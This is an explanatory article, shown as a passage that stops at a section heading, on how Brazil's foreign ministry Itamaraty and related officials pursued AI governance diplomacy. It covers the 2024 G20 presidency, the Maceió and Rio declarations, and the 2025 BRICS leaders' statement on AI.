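# Brazil's foreign ministry (Itamaraty) and its AI diplomacy

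## The ministry and the officials who speak for Brazil on AI

Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is known as Itamaraty, after the palace in Rio de Janeiro that housed it before its move to Brasília. Its present headquarters has the same name. Mauro Vieira, a career ambassador, has led the ministry since January 2023. Since then, its diplomats have argued that governments should work out rules for artificial intelligence through the United Nations, with a real say for developing countries. Brazil chaired the G20 in 2024 and the BRICS group in 2025, which gave them good opportunities to make this case.

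Most of the people who make this argument are career diplomats. They enter by public examination, train at the ministry's Rio Branco Institute, and rise from third secretary to ambassador while moving every few years between Brasília and posts abroad. The system provides continuity when presidents change, but it also means that hardly anyone stays with one subject for long. Ronaldo Costa Filho, for instance, headed Brazil's mission to the UN in New York before he became consul-general in San Francisco, where he reported on AI companies.

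Itamaraty, formally the Ministério das Relações Exteriores, has no secretariat dedicated to AI. Its website lists one secretariat for multilateral political affairs, another for economic and financial affairs, and a third that covers trade promotion, science, technology and innovation, and culture. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Decreto nº 11.357* (2023), which sets this structure, places the department for international organisations under the multilateral secretariat. Different secretariats therefore handle a UN resolution on AI and a trade mission for AI start-ups.

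### What a summit text or a UN resolution can bind

The G20 brings together nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff. The country in the chair steers the drafting of a declaration, every member has to accept the wording, and the leaders then publish it. BRICS works in much the same way. It began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, added South Africa a little later, and has since grown to eleven members. A declaration from either group is a political commitment that no court can enforce. Diplomats get more lasting use from it as agreed language, which they quote in the next negotiation when someone tries to reopen the point.

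Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the UN General Assembly, which partly explains its appeal to countries without large AI companies. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can only make recommendations to states, so its resolutions cannot oblige a government or a company to change how it trains a model. Its binding decisions are limited to the UN's own affairs, such as the budget and the bodies the Assembly sets up. In 2025 it set up two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel now has 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of governments and other participants, first met in Geneva in July 2026.

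In July 2026, Brazil was among 29 countries that signed the agreement for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative with its seat in Shanghai. In Brazil, Congress has to approve a treaty like this one before the president can ratify it. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported in November that China had become the first country to ratify the agreement, so Brazil had not done so by then.

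### Mauro Vieira and the Paris speech

Vieira made his fullest statement on AI on 10 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a French-hosted meeting of governments, companies and researchers. He spoke on a panel about effective and inclusive governance. According to the ministry's press note, which O Mundo Diplomático reprinted, he warned that AI could seriously harm democratic systems if it stayed "without controls in the hands of a few actors". He asked for an inclusive process of international governance that adequately represents developing countries and involves institutions such as the UN.

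TV BRICS's *Brazil places AI governance at top of BRICS and G20 negotiation agenda* reports that Vieira wanted the UN to lead on AI governance and to use the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024, as its roadmap. He linked AI to information integrity (the reliability of public information), which Brazil had put on the G20's agenda. He also looked ahead to COP30, the climate conference that Brazil would host in Belém in November 2025.

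The "few actors" of the Paris speech could be companies or states. Vieira came closer to saying which he meant later in 2025, during Brazil's BRICS chairmanship. Embassy News quotes him as saying that a handful of actors must not dictate AI governance while everyone else adapts to rules they had no part in making. He called for a "multilateral" approach, in which governments decide. This complaint about who makes international rules is separate from the complaint about what powerful technology firms can do to a democracy. A country can act on the second alone, by passing laws, but Brazil needs other countries to agree before it can change how international rules are made. Better representation would not by itself solve the problem with technology firms, since even a geographically balanced UN body would have no power over a company.

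Brazil signed the closing declaration in Paris, as did China, India, France and Germany. The United States and the United Kingdom did not.

The ministry had prepared by holding a seminar on AI and climate change with the science ministry at the Itamaraty Palace on 28 January. Vieira took part in the opening. ITS Rio's *Artificial Intelligence and Climate Change*, the English report of the seminar, records a count by Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Catholic University of São Paulo, of about 11,800 data centres worldwide, including 5,388 in the United States, 499 in China and 119 in Brazil. The count is a crude measure because it includes both small server halls and giant campuses as single sites, but it gives an idea of the imbalance that Brazilian officials have in mind. Speakers also argued that Brazil should host data centres because its electricity is mostly renewable.

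The following day, the ministry, the French embassy and the free-expression group ARTIGO 19 (2025) held a consultation where Brazilian digital-rights organisations presented their priorities for Paris. Their document had a section headed sovereignty.

### The sherpa and the mission in New York

While ministers give the speeches, a sherpa negotiates each summit declaration on behalf of a head of state or government in the months before the leaders meet. Mauricio Lyrio was the sherpa for Brazil's G20 presidency in 2024. He then replaced Eduardo Saboia as BRICS sherpa for Brazil's 2025 chairmanship, under which the sherpas first met in Brasília on 25 and 26 February. A professor interviewed by Brasil de Fato thought the change was sensible because Lyrio already had working relations with his counterparts, and Brazil, India and South Africa had cooperated well in the G20. Lyrio therefore oversaw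 both of the leaders' declarations in which Brazil had the most influence over the wording on AI.

Lyrio has been ambassador to Mexico and Australia and took part in the talks over US tariffs on Brazil. In November 2026, *Lula ainda reflete sobre novo time da Esplanada* (Ribeiro, 2026) described him as the current secretary for climate, energy and environment.

Brazil's permanent mission in New York handles the country's AI diplomacy at the UN. Its diplomats negotiate General Assembly resolutions paragraph by paragraph, often together with the G77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating group. Norberto Moretti, whom the foreign ministry identifies as the mission's deputy permanent representative, delivered a Brazilian statement on AI on 25 September 2025.

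### Garcia and "innovation diplomacy"

Eugênio Vargas Garcia has supplied much of the thinking behind the ministry's technology policy. He has a doctorate in the history of international relations and advised the president of the UN General Assembly from 2018 to 2020. He then went to San Francisco as deputy consul-general and head of the consulate's science and technology section. By January 2025 he was back in Brasília as director of the department for science, technology, innovation and intellectual property, a post he still held in May 2025.

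*A Green-Digital Post-Bicentennial* (Garcia, 2022), an essay he published from San Francisco, divides Brazil's foreign policy into three phases of about a century each. The first rests on exports of primary goods, the second on industrialisation, and the third, still to be built, on a "green-digital" economy. Garcia argues that diplomacy cannot get far ahead of the economy that supports it, so skilled negotiation could not make up for Brazil coming late to the current industrial revolution. Brazil came late to each of the earlier ones, and as recently as 1961 primary products made up 96% of its exports.

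That reasoning leads to what Garcia calls innovation diplomacy. Denmark began the trend for "tech diplomacy" in 2017, when it appointed an ambassador to deal directly with technology companies in Silicon Valley. Speaking in São Paulo on 12 May 2025 to ABES, the Brazilian software industry's association, Garcia described the Brazilian version as an attempt to put economic and social development at the centre. It works through a network of 65 science, technology and innovation sections (SECTECs) in embassies and consulates, which look for investors, help Brazilian start-ups go abroad and promote Brazil as a place for innovation. According to Anprotec (2025), an association of science parks and business incubators, the official rationale for the 2024 programme is that Brazil has to build technological capacity at home and connect with the main centres of innovation abroad.

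Garcia told the software companies that Brazil wanted a digital sovereignty that was "competitive and open". He meant that Brazil would strengthen its national capabilities through partnerships, without closing its market or trying to make everything itself. That message suits an audience of firms that sell and build on foreign software, but it leaves open the hard question of which capabilities a country must own and which it can safely rent. Garcia did cite a national AI plan and the purchase of a supercomputer as parts of the strategy.

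He described coordination within the government in Brasília as an obstacle. The ministry first had to coordinate its own departments, he said, and then work with the ministries of industry, finance, management and science, and with the telecommunications regulator. He therefore welcomed the revival of an interministerial committee on digital transformation.

Garcia emphasises "multistakeholder" governance, while his minister, Vieira, uses the word "multilateral". In an interview with the American non-profit All Tech Is Human, *How Eugenio V Garcia is Helping to Co-Create a Better Tech Future*, Garcia argues that global governance can succeed only if companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments, and developing countries are active. The two positions are compatible if governments decide and others advise, but they differ on whether companies should have a vote. Garcia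 also says diplomats should be "bilingual" in diplomacy and technology.

### A cable from San Francisco

Cables from the San Francisco consulate, which The Intercept Brasil published in March 2026, give some evidence of what a SECTEC produces day to day. One six-page cable (Consbras São Francisco, 2025) describes a visit to Silicon Valley from 22 to 25 September 2025 by members of the Chamber of Deputies' special committee on AI. They had come to discuss Bill 2338/2023, the proposed general AI law then before the committee. A free-market caucus in Congress led the delegation, which included the committee's chair, Luisa Canziani, and the bill's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, as well as state officials and people from Brazilian finance.

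The visitors met Sam Altman of OpenAI and a team from Anthropic, and went to Apple, Nvidia, xAI, Scale AI and Palantir. Much of the cable is a digest of what their hosts told them:

- Apple had no objection to the AI bill. It worried about a different one, Bill 4,675/2025, which would impose special duties on large digital platforms, and it warned that compulsory interoperability could keep some features out of Brazil.
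- Nvidia urged the state to store public data locally. Otherwise, it argued, Brazil would give its data away and later pay dearly for AI that foreign firms had trained on them.
- Anthropic's Michael Sellitto advised legislators to concentrate on gaps that no existing regulator covers, and supported mandatory red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, before a frontier model goes on sale.

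All of these companies had something to gain or lose from Brazilian policy. Nvidia, for instance, could sell more chips if Brazil accepted its sovereignty argument. The consulate passes on most of the companies' arguments without comment.

Costa Filho, who signed the cable, adds his own comments twice. After Apple's complaint, which the company had framed as protection of users' data, he notes that the bill's requirements could expose internal designs and trade secrets. This can be read as revealing Apple's motive or as strengthening its case. In his other, plainer comment, he writes that the safeguards Anthropic described largely match OpenAI's internal policies. He concludes that Brazil could write them into law, with a duty to notify the security authorities, without driving these companies from the market or hurting local start-ups that build on their models. This is a diplomat abroad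 giving his opinion on a domestic bill, and he disagrees with the common industry warning that safety rules would scare off suppliers.

The SECTEC also worked with the finance ministry to organise part of the programme, a session at Credo AI, a firm that sells help with AI regulation. The consulate had the cable forwarded to the other posts with science sections. The document has the lowest classification, *ostensivo* (open), which may explain its courteous tone.

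### The presidency and the other ministries

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva sets the direction of foreign policy, and he speaks more bluntly about technology than his diplomats do. In the text of his November 2026 address to the South-East Asian association ASEAN, he says that big technology companies cannot override national sovereignty (The Rio Times, *Lula Text Says Big Tech Power Is a Threat*, 2026). He has also said that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries. Xinhua's *Adhesión de Brasil a entidad sobre IA impulsada por China* (2026) reports that statement alongside the government's position that Brazil should depend on neither a Chinese nor a Western technological model.

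Celso Amorim, a former foreign minister, advises Lula from the presidential palace and does not answer to Vieira. On 16 June 2026 he told a security conference in Rio that the United States and China were the two poles of the AI race, with Latin America and Europe behind. Technology, he said, "multiplies power, asymmetries and is never neutral". Patrick (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race* that Amorim thinks Brazil should side with neither power, draw capital and technology from both, and use BRICS and the Global South to keep its balance.

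Garcia warned against relying on that sort of position in a 2022 essay. He gave the example of Brazil winning American help for its steel industry in 1940, when Washington needed allies, and losing that leverage when the war ended. He concluded that bargaining between great powers may work occasionally but cannot sustain a long-term strategy. He was writing about another century and in a personal capacity, but his objection also applies to Amorim's plan. The plan depends on both powers thinking Brazil is worth courting, which Brazil does not control.

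China sought closer cooperation with Brazil on AI in 2026. Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, welcomed Brazil's decision to join the new AI organisation when he met Amorim in Beijing on 16 September, according to China Daily's *China ready to boost AI cooperation with Brazil* (2026). All the remarks on AI in this state-media account are Wang's, while Amorim spoke of closer coordination in BRICS and other multilateral forums.

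Several ministries besides Itamaraty handle AI, as the Shanghai signing in July also showed. Esther Dweck, the minister of management and innovation in public services, represented Brazil at the ceremony. Itamaraty issued the explanatory note, which endorses AI that is safe, ethical and "human-centred", as quoted in *Brasil adere a iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (Farinelli, 2026). In 2024, the Ministry of Communications led the G20's digital working group, which prepared the ministers' declaration in Maceió. The science ministry is in charge of the national AI plan, and one of its directors presented the plan at the seminar in Itamaraty's palace.

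### The 2026 election and the ministry's leadership

Lula won a fourth term in the runoff of 25 October 2026, with 51.79% of the valid votes against 48.21% for Flávio Bolsonaro, son of the former president. Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026) reports that Lula called for stronger digital regulation in his victory speech, after what he described as foreign interference through online platforms. It and PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) both report that Bolsonaro rejected the result and asked for it to be annulled. The inauguration is due on 5 January 2027. Lula will face a conservative Congress, which has to approve treaties.

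Vieira will probably stay, though Lula had announced nothing about the post by early December. At the end of November, Lula had confirmed only the first member of his new cabinet (Verenicz, 2026, *Quem serão os ministros de Lula em 2027?*). Ribeiro wrote on 21 November that Lyrio was ready to take over the ministry. But ten days later, aides told Diário do Centro do Mundo (*Lula deve manter Mauro Vieira no Itamaraty e avalia sucessão na diplomacia*, 2026) that they expected Vieira to remain for at least part of the term, with Lyrio and Audo Faleiro, a diplomat in the presidential palace, as possible successors. Correio do Brasil (*Itamaraty tende a ficar com o atual chanceler, durante o quarto mandato*, 2026) also expected Vieira to stay, despite some discontent inside the ministry.

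A change of secretary-general, the ministry's second-in-command, looks more certain. Maria Laura da Rocha, who holds the job, is due to leave for a post abroad, and some diplomats think her successor will be well placed to become minister later. If Lyrio, who negotiated Brazil's G20 and BRICS texts, replaces her, he could later run the country's foreign policy.

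## AI in Brazil's G20 presidency, 2024

Brazil took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2023, a month after the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Marcelo Martinez, a Brazilian diplomat who worked on the presidency, later recalled that governments at Bletchley had discussed risks and ethics but not development. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Digital Cooperation for Inclusive Development* (2025), he said this was why Brazil took AI to the G20's Digital Economy Working Group, where it wanted governments to discuss who would benefit from the technology.

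The country holding the G20 presidency opens a working group's year with an issue note setting out what it wants the group to discuss. Brazil chose four themes: connectivity, digital government, information integrity and AI. G20 Brazil's *Digital Economy* page argues that existing debates on AI focused on generative models and ethical use, and did not go deep enough into the concentration of skills, datasets and infrastructure in a few hands. As a result, it says, AI did not reflect the world's variety of languages, cultures and races. Over the next ten months, Brazil got the point about languages and cultures into an agreed text, but not the point about concentration.

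### Who ran the digital work

The G20 has a finance track, for finance ministries and central banks, and a sherpa track, which handles nearly everything else. The digital group belongs to the sherpa track, which Mauricio Lyrio led for Brazil. G20 Brazil's *Digital Economy WG* reports that Juscelino Filho, the communications minister, publicly presented the group's four themes. Specialists from across the government then took one theme each. Renata Mielli of the science ministry covered AI, João Brant of the presidency's communication secretariat covered information integrity, the management ministry covered digital government, and the communications ministry covered connectivity.

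Itamaraty provided the group's coordinator, Ambassador Luciano Mazza, then head of the science and technology department that Eugênio Garcia later led. The division of labour suggests that the science ministry supplied most of the content on AI, while Mazza had to coordinate the Brazilian side and persuade the other members. Martinez counted more than 50 people from more than 15 Brazilian organisations, who began work about a year before the presidency and held 13 coordination meetings. Itamaraty was more directly involved in the leaders' declaration, through Lyrio.

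Martinez called the presidency "an opportunity and a contradiction" for a country that defends multilateralism, since most countries are not members of the G20. Brazil could use the presidency to promote its views, but it had to avoid seeming to set rules for non-members.

### From Brasília to São Luís

At the group's first meeting, early in 2024, Mielli said that a few companies, rather than a few countries, controlled the production of AI. *Grupo de economia digital do G20 apresenta os primeiros resultados*, a report by Serpro, the state IT company that hosted the meeting, also quotes Daniel Cavalcanti of the communications ministry, who said that a text with G20 consensus has a better chance of approval in any multilateral forum.

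The science ministry held a seminar on AI in Brasília on 17 April, with Itamaraty among the supporters. Maria Laura da Rocha, the foreign ministry's secretary-general, said there that today's AI is "neither intelligent nor artificial". She argued that AI is a human creation, so people around the world should develop and apply it according to their own interests.

*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Social Equity and Sustainable Development*, the chair's summary from the G20 Digital Economy Working Group, is much blunter than anything the G20 later agreed, partly because no government had to sign it. Participants noted that developed countries had 80% of the world's data centres, and worried that developing countries would become mere exporters of data. They held a separate session on digital sovereignty, and four tasks emerged for developing countries: train specialists, write data policies,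 invest in computing power, and regulate platforms and services. Participants also wanted countries to make their rules compatible in a way that was "emancipatory and not colonizing".

Mielli shared a first draft on AI with the other members when the group met in São Luís from 11 to 13 June. According to G20 Brazil's *G20 Radio Bulletin 111* (2024), Mazza said at the meeting that members were generally accepting Brazil's proposals. Negotiators had agreed on the text by 11 September, two days before the ministers met in Maceió.

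### What the ministers agreed in Maceió

The G20 (2024) published the result as the *Maceió Ministerial Declaration on Digital Inclusion for All*. Its section on AI uses Brazil's framing in the heading, "Artificial Intelligence for inclusive sustainable development and inequality reduction". In the section's seven paragraphs, ministers "commit" to some things, "call for" others, and only "acknowledge" or "welcome" the rest.

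The ministers' firmest promise is to follow "risk-based and human-centric, development-oriented, innovation-friendly" approaches to AI policy. A government that regulates heavily and one that hardly regulates could both claim to do this already. On capacity-building, the ministers call for joint research, knowledge sharing and "voluntary technology transfer", all "on mutually agreed terms", so companies and governments can decline to share their technology without breaking a promise. They also stress the importance of computing power, technical expertise and open-source systems for developing countries, but they commit no specific sum, set no deadline and name no body to provide them.

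Brazil had complained about concentration, but the ministers used milder language about divides. They recognised disparities within and between countries "in terms of conditions, possibilities and capacities", but did not mention the few companies that Mielli had singled out. The AI section does not mention sovereignty either. The closest equivalent is in an annex, where Brazil's presidency recommends support to help poorer countries "determine their own digital and AI future". The ministers took up more of the point about diversity, agreeing that AI systems "should seek to reflect" a range of linguistic, sociocultural, racial and geographical contexts, and should draw on representative datasets.

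Brazil also produced several supporting documents of differing status. Ministers "welcome" the annex on the resources countries need for AI, but they only record that Brazil "presented" a toolkit for assessing a country's readiness for AI and "introduced" a survey of AI in public services. The recommendations in the annex are still the presidency's. According to Martinez, the group produced 11 documents that year, one of which was a G20 product. He took this as a sign of how hard it is to reach consensus there.

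### The São Luís Declaration

The G20 takes advice from engagement groups, which represent different parts of society. On 10 September 2024, the groups for civil society (C20), labour (L20), think tanks (T20) and women (W20) issued a joint text on AI, the *São Luís Declaration*. It was named after the city where a T20 event in June had laid the groundwork. The declaration is a useful measure of how far the G20 ministers were prepared to go.

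| What the four groups asked for | What the ministers agreed in Maceió |
|---|---|
| AI that reflects more languages, cultures and races | Included, as something AI systems "should seek" to do |
| Skills and computing power for developing countries | Included in general terms |
| Public funding through development aid | Absent |
| Mandatory impact assessments for high-risk AI, with external audits | No duty; an annex suggests encouraging digital companies to publish human rights checks on information integrity |
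| A scientific panel like the UN's climate panel, based in the Global South | Absent; ministers await a report from the UN's advisory body on AI |
| Reform of intellectual property rules | Absent; ministers ask for respect for intellectual property rights |
| Collective bargaining and a say for workers in AI policy | Absent |

The ministers therefore shared the groups' general aims but left out nearly everything that would have cost money or created a legal duty. Even the overlap is weak evidence that the groups influenced the ministers. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *G20 Engagement Groups Issue Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the groups planned to deliver their text at the working group's last meeting. By then the negotiators were finishing their own. Any influence would have had to come from earlier contacts, such as the April seminar that the C20 and T20 supported.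 In their closing thanks, the ministers name six engagement groups, but not the L20.

Labour had more success in Rio, where the leaders encouraged companies to consult workers when bringing digital technologies into the workplace and welcomed labour ministers' decision to draw up guidelines on AI at work.

### Information integrity and the climate initiative

Information integrity was the riskiest of the four themes. The G20 had never discussed it, and Martinez said Brazil feared that members would reject it as outside the group's mandate. Jim Paterson, who worked on South Africa's presidency the following year, agreed that they easily could have. He attributed its acceptance to skilful Brazilian presentations and good timing, since many governments faced elections in 2024 and were worried about what was happening online.

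The Maceió text became the first G20 ministerial declaration to cover information integrity, according to G20 Brazil's *For the first time, the fight against disinformation will be part of* (2024). The ministers define information integrity as people's ability to get dependable and accurate information from varied sources when they need it. They want AI that personalises, moderates or generates content to be ethical, transparent, auditable and accountable, under human oversight. An annex lists policies that governments may choose from, including media literacy, support for journalism, access to platforms' data for independent researchers, and regulation or self-regulation of platforms and AI systems.

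Brant told the Associated Press (*G20 nations agree to join efforts to fight disinformation*) that he hoped the leaders would refer to this in their own declaration. In Rio, the leaders repeated the ministers' concern about AI and disinformation and the call for platforms to be transparent, but their declaration does not use the phrase "information integrity". They also left out the ministers' remark that economic incentives make the problem worse, the closest the Maceió text came to criticising the platforms' business model.

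At a side event in 2024, Brazil also announced a Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change, in partnership with the UN and UNESCO. *G20 Brazil Summit* (Santos, 2024), a review by a member of the C20's technology group, describes the initiative's purpose as gathering and producing data on how disinformation affects climate action, ahead of COP30 in Belém. Brazil launched the initiative at the November summit, and it became a fund at UNESCO. By July 2025, the first call had drawn more than 500 project proposals. Several countries had joined by then, but only Brazil had paid into the fund.

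Martinez thought the fund worked because Brazil had never framed it as a G20 initiative. When Brazil tried to discuss money for digital infrastructure in the working group, several members immediately replied that finance was outside the group's mandate. The fund, the only project from the digital agenda with money attached, therefore had to be kept outside the G20.

### The leaders' text in Rio

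G20 leaders met in Rio de Janeiro on 18 and 19 November. The *Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration* (G20, 2024) has three paragraphs on AI. Much of the first comes from the declaration that leaders adopted in New Delhi in September 2023, under India's presidency (available online from the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto). The opening sentence, on AI's promise of prosperity, is the same in both, as is the promise to "equitably share its benefits". Both also favour a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach".

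Brazil's additions concern who takes part in governance:

- Leaders recognise the need to bring in "the voices of developed and developing countries" when they discuss international governance of AI.
- They recognise the UN's role in promoting cooperation on AI, "alongside other existing fora".
- They call for cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries, because digital divides are growing.
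- They reaffirm UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI as well as the G20's own AI principles of 2019.

In the second of these, Brazil got part of what it wanted. Itamaraty wants the UN to lead on AI, but the leaders accepted the UN as one forum among several. This was still a gain, because the New Delhi passage on AI had not mentioned the UN as a forum.

The AI passage also moved. In the New Delhi declaration, it came at the end of a chapter on technology and digital public infrastructure. In the Rio declaration, it came under "The Reform of Global Governance Institutions", after sections on the UN, the international financial system and world trade. Reforming these institutions was one of the presidency's three priorities and a longstanding goal of Brazilian diplomacy. The move put AI among the subjects on which developing countries were asking for more say, and was probably the clearest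 change to the text made by the sherpas rather than the digital ministries.

The declaration addresses Brazil's other theme, inequality, more strongly outside the AI section. In an earlier paragraph, the leaders "commit to harness the potential of digital and emerging technologies to reduce inequalities". The AI section mostly uses softer verbs, such as "recognize", "call for" and "will seek to promote". At the end of the section, the leaders look ahead to discussions in a high-level initiative or task force on AI under South Africa's presidency, which put AI on the next year's agenda.

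### South Africa, the United States and the worth of a consensus text

South Africa set up the task force and kept AI as a priority of the digital group, but it could not get the same agreement as Brazil. G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), the outcome of a meeting in Cape Town on 30 September, is a chair's statement, which a presidency can issue without every member's consent. It repeats all the adjectives from Maceió, from "risk-based" to "innovation-friendly". It reduces information integrity to a paragraph on deepfakes, which records that "some G20 members" attended a workshop. The main addition was an AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform to widen access to computing power, training and data.

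The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025. The leaders who attended adopted a declaration with a section on AI that recalled the commitments made at the New Delhi and Rio summits (Digital Policy Alert, *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*, 2025).

The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025 and announced three themes: fewer regulatory burdens, affordable energy and new technologies. LatestLY reported that it held the first sherpa meeting without South Africa. Before a two-day meeting on AI in North Carolina in September 2026, a White House official said that the United States would ask members not to create new institutions to govern AI, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that all G20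 members backed principles that favour innovation, existing sectoral regulators, and rules aimed at demonstrated rather than hypothetical harms. The leaders are due to meet in Miami in December.

Brazil's year of work can be criticised for producing texts that are voluntary and too general to require any government to change anything. The G20 Research Group's scoring partly supports this criticism. In *The Rio Summit's Solid Decision-Making Performance*, Kirton and Warren (2024) counted 174 commitments in the Rio declaration, against 242 in New Delhi, and gave the leaders a B−. But the count covers every subject from hunger to tax and treats weak and strong promises alike.

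Brazilian officials would reply, as Cavalcanti argued at the first meeting, that even general wording is useful in later negotiations because the United States, China, Russia and the European Union have all accepted it. Martinez, for example, believed that the G20's work had helped get information integrity into the UN's Global Digital Compact, though he acknowledged that the OECD (the rich countries' policy organisation) and the UN's own communications department were already pushing for it. UN members adopted the compact nine days after the Maceió meeting, so any effect the G20 had probably came from the months of discussion beforehand.

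The reply fairly describes how diplomats use such texts, but the events of 2026 show its weakness. Consensus wording lasts inside the G20 only while the chair wants to build on it. Members also did not have to disown the Rio declaration to back the American principles, because the declaration had already endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach and promised no new institution beyond a task force for South Africa's presidency.

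## The BRICS leaders' statement on AI, July 2025

Brazil took over the BRICS chair in January 2025, a month after handing the G20 presidency to South Africa, and made AI governance one of its six priorities for the year. Neither the United States nor any EU member belongs to BRICS, so Brazil could hope for wording on the UN and sovereignty that it had not obtained from the G20.

The eleven members of BRICS were Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They had very different interests in AI, since the group included both China, which competes with the United States for the lead in the technology, and Ethiopia, which is not part of that competition.

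### How eleven governments came to agree

Lula proposed a leaders' declaration on AI governance "for development" on 26 February, when he opened the first meeting of the BRICS sherpas in Brasília. Brasil de Fato asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the proposal the next day, and the ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, said China supported a larger role for BRICS countries in governing AI. The words "for development" were later dropped from the title.

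Little is known about the talks apart from Mauricio Lyrio's role as Brazil's sherpa. The chairmanship's published accounts of the summit do not identify who drafted the AI statement or which government asked for which wording.

Several groups of ministers dealt with AI before the leaders did. CADE's *AI governance takes center stage as BRICS ministers sign new declaration* reports that the labour ministers stressed both open-source development and international scientific and technological cooperation, which the leaders' text also combines. The science ministers signed a declaration touching on AI at the Itamaraty Palace on 25 June, according to Souto. The foreign ministers' meeting in Rio in April produced only BRICS's *Chair's Statement of the Meeting of Ministers of Foreign Affairs/International Relations* (2025) and no joint declaration, so agreement among the eleven members was not guaranteed.

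The leaders issued their statement on AI on the evening of Sunday 6 July (Cardoso, 2025, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*). It was one of three separate texts on Brazil's priorities; the other two covered climate finance and diseases linked to poverty. D'Auria writes on the chairmanship's website that AI governance had never before been prominent on the BRICS agenda (*BRICS Summit signs historic commitment in Rio*). Lula told that day's session that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*), but the statement he signed contains nothing so pointed.

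### The UN at the centre, with governments in charge

The BRICS statement contains 21 guidelines, each under its own heading, in five groups: multilateralism and sovereignty; markets, data and access to technology; equity and sustainable development; ethical and trustworthy AI; and the road ahead.

The statement's first heading is "The United Nations is Central to Global AI Governance". That goes further than the G20 leaders' text, which made the UN one forum among several. BRICS leaders want to govern AI through the UN system and treat regional and multistakeholder frameworks as complementary. They write that fragmentation and duplication "must be avoided at all costs". A year later, Brazil and China both signed the agreement for a new AI organisation in Shanghai. That is hard to reconcile with the BRICS position unless the organisation turns out to do work that the UN does not.

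The leaders promise to cooperate closely with companies, researchers and civil society, but they reserve the "fundamental and leading role" for governments. On this point the text is closer to Mauro Vieira's "multilateral" position than to Eugênio Garcia's "multistakeholder" one.

The statement gives digital sovereignty its own heading, whereas the G20's digital ministers had left it out of their section on AI in Maceió. The leaders support the right of every country to write its own rules for AI, develop its own research and "foster technological autonomy". They set few conditions on those rules beyond "upholding fundamental rights". Brazil's proposed AI law and China's much tighter control of online content both qualify, which helps explain why both governments could sign. In the next guideline, the leaders also want to avoid "regulatory fragmentation", which is likely if every country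 writes its own rules. Their main remedy is compatible technical standards.

The summit's main text, BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), summarises the AI statement in one paragraph, with small changes. It describes AI's promise as a "more prosperous" rather than a "more equitable" future. It calls for governance that meets the needs of all countries, "including" rather than "especially" those of the Global South. It also adds that international collaboration must be "in accordance with sovereign laws". All three changes move away from Brazil's theme of inequality, and more people read the declaration than the AI statement.

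### Access, open source and standards

The leaders declare that all countries "have the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". They call for cooperation to ease access to AI technology and its "critical components", which would include advanced chips. China, Russia and Iran can read this as a complaint about American export controls, which apply to all three. For Ethiopia or Brazil, cost and skills matter more than export controls. Because the text mentions neither chips nor the United States, each government can interpret it differently.

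The statement says little about funding. The leaders want to close gaps in infrastructure through "domestic measures, including multilateral development banks", though a multilateral bank is not a domestic measure. The statement does not name BRICS's own bank, the New Development Bank, even though BRICS Brasil's *Artificial Intelligence Governance in BRICS* had given it a key role in financing AI projects.

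Open-source AI means systems whose code or trained parameters anyone can inspect, adapt and reuse. The leaders encourage it because it helps countries build skills and lets outsiders "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" safe systems. They also favour specialised models that use fewer resources, which poorer countries could more easily afford. But no member commits to opening any of its own systems, and the leaders do not discuss the drawback that criminals can adapt open models as easily as researchers can.

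In the guideline on standards, the leaders say that nobody should use standard-setting to keep smaller companies and developing economies out of a market. A technical standard may specify how a developer tests a system or how two systems exchange data. A country that had no part in writing it may still have to meet it to export, and small firms find the cost of compliance hardest to bear. The leaders want the public sector and specialised UN agencies to help write the standards, alongside the existing standards organisations.

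### Artificial general intelligence and "a few actors"

The leaders refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) without defining it. The term usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. They ask for ethical research and responsible deployment, with aims that include economic growth in developing countries. They warn that AGI could deepen inequality and create new forms of technological dependence if it were "concentrated in the hands of a few actors".

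In Paris, Vieira had used almost the same phrase about AI in general. Brazil now had the phrase in a leaders' statement, but only as a warning about AGI, not as a complaint about the companies that dominate AI today.

The warning also concerns only who owns AGI. The leaders do not mention that people could lose control of it, and they propose no tests or limits for its developers. Elsewhere they ask for "ultimate authority and oversight from humans" and for attention to "both immediate and long-term risks", but again do not say what anyone should do.

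### Civilian AI only

The guidelines "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain", which excludes autonomous weapons, target selection and all other military uses. The leaders give no reason, but the need for consensus is a likely one. Russia was at war in Ukraine, Iran had come under attack the month before, and China and India have a disputed border. As chair, Brazil had little to gain from raising military AI if it wanted a text by July, and it could pursue its own position on the subject at the UN.

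The boundary between civilian and military AI is less clear than the word "strictly" suggests, because many systems have both kinds of customers and the leaders do not explain how to treat them. Policing falls on the civilian side, and the leaders "seek to support" AI in sectors including "security", but they set no specific conditions for facial recognition or other police uses.

### Copyright and fair pay

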